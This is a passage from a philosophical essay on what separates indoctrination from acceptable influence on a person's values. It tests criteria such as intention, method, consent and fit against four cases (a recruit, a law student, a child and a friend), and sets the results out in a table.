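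Indoctrinators also work with what people already value, which Lopez recognizes as a difficulty. Koresh exploited his followers' need for approval and belonging, so we could say that they, like the man in the jungle, learned what they really wanted. We could even say this about Orwell's Winston Smith, who betrays the woman he loves when his torturers threaten him with rats, but it would be absurd to conclude that they helped him express himself. If finding out what Winston will give up under pressure doesn't make the result authentic, it is hard to see why it should for the man in the jungle.

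It seems more plausible that the jungle harmed the knitter as much as an indoctrinator would have. Either way, he has lost the same way of life, and his new life is just as bad by his earlier values. But if an indoctrinator was responsible, he also has someone to blame for usurping his authority over his own life, which a jungle can't do because it doesn't make decisions for anyone.

An indoctrinator's involvement can therefore explain a wrong even when it doesn't increase the harm. But this doesn't mean that everyone who changes another person's values wrongs them. Lopez once thought of himself as an actor and couldn't imagine leaving the theatre, but after several years among theatre people he came to dislike their company, without anyone having planned it. He also says that deliberately giving him a love of arugula would do little or no harm, because he doesn't much care whether he likes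 it.

### Comparing the dividing lines

There may be no natural boundary between indoctrination and other influences. Lang quotes Luise and David McCarty, who say: "It is an abstract line; if we do not draw it, nothing gets drawn." Lang himself argues that twentieth-century writers drew the line in a way that served liberalism, and especially its ideal of the rationally autonomous individual. But even if we have to draw the line ourselves, some ways of drawing it fit our other judgements better than others. Consider four people:

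- The *recruit* is the fire guard. He volunteered, but his recruiter never told him that training would change what he cares about.
- The *law student* has professors who want her to become a zealous advocate. She enrolled to learn the law and still thinks she should hand over the photograph.
- The *child* is three. Her father tells her not to hit people and sends her to her room when she does. He hopes she will understand why when she is older.
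- The *friend* is a woman whose neighbour takes her birdwatching every Sunday. He tells her he hopes she will come to love it, and after a year she does.

Most people would most readily call the recruit's training indoctrination, would be less sure about the law student's, and would be unwilling to say that anything has gone wrong with the child or the friend. They could be mistaken, but we would need a good argument to condemn the father or the neighbour. In the table, "yes" means that the influence counts as indoctrination if we draw the line there.

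| Dividing line | Recruit | Law student | Child | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intention:** someone means to change what the person cares about | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Hare's intention:** someone means to stop the person from thinking independently | Perhaps | Probably not | No | No |
| **Method:** the change comes about mainly by means other than reasons | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| **Openness to revision:** the person can't take reasons against the value seriously | Depends on the graduate | Depends on the graduate | Yes, for now | No |
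| **Breadth:** the value affects most of the person's life | Yes | Not unless it spreads | Yes | No |
| **Consent:** the person didn't give informed agreement to the change | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Fit:** the value conflicts with what the person cared about before | Depends on the recruit | Yes | Hardly | No |

Someone intends to change another person's values in all four cases, so that intention can't distinguish the recruit from the friend. Hare's version correctly clears the father and the neighbour. But it also clears drill instructors who mean to teach soldiers judgement later and never do. It may clear the law professors too, since most of them want students who can think.

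If we count every method except argument as indoctrination, we misclassify both the child and the friend, because scolding and pleasant Sundays aren't arguments. We could instead count only punishment, ridicule, deceit and isolation. The neighbour would then not be indoctrinating anyone, but the law professors would be, because they use mockery. The father would still count as indoctrinating his daughter, because he sends her to her room. We could excuse him because he is right that hitting is wrong, as Hohl would, but then the distinction depends on content as well as method.

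Openness to revision helps distinguish between graduates of the same course. It is a poor test for the child, who is too young to take reasons seriously whatever her father does. It would be fairer to judge her at eighteen, or to say that she doesn't need to consider hitting people for fun as an alternative. The test also fails to detect the wrong done to a recruit whose recruiter misled him but who can still change his mind.

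Breadth correctly separates the recruit from the friend, but it misclassifies the child. A rule against hitting affects how she treats everyone she will ever meet, which is part of what makes it a good moral rule. A narrow change can also be objectionable. If a hypnotist secretly destroyed a man's enjoyment of folk songs, most of the man's life would be unchanged, but he would be right to be angry.

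Consent works well as a test for the three adults. The friend knew what her neighbour was hoping for and could have stayed in bed. The recruit and the law student agreed to take a course, but not to everything it would do to them. But the child can't consent to any upbringing, so if we applied the test to her, we would have to condemn all parents. We would also have to condemn many harmless influences between adults who never discuss them, such as a colleague's enthusiasm for cricket.

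Testing for indoctrination by whether new values fit a person's earlier ones gives the expected answer about the child and the friend, but the wrong answer in other cases. By this test, a sect that brought up a girl from birth did not indoctrinate her, and an army does not indoctrinate Helen, who always wanted to be a soldier, when it lies to her about what her training will do to her. The test also counts against whoever trained Victor to stop enjoying other people's fear.

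The child is a difficult case for more of these distinctions than anyone else is. For adults, we can sort most cases by asking whether they knew what the other person was trying to do and whether they could refuse without losing much. The answers can change over time. If the neighbour starts sulking whenever his friend spends a Sunday with someone else, or tells her that people who don't like birds are shallow, he has begun to behave like an indoctrinator, even if she loves the birds as much as before.
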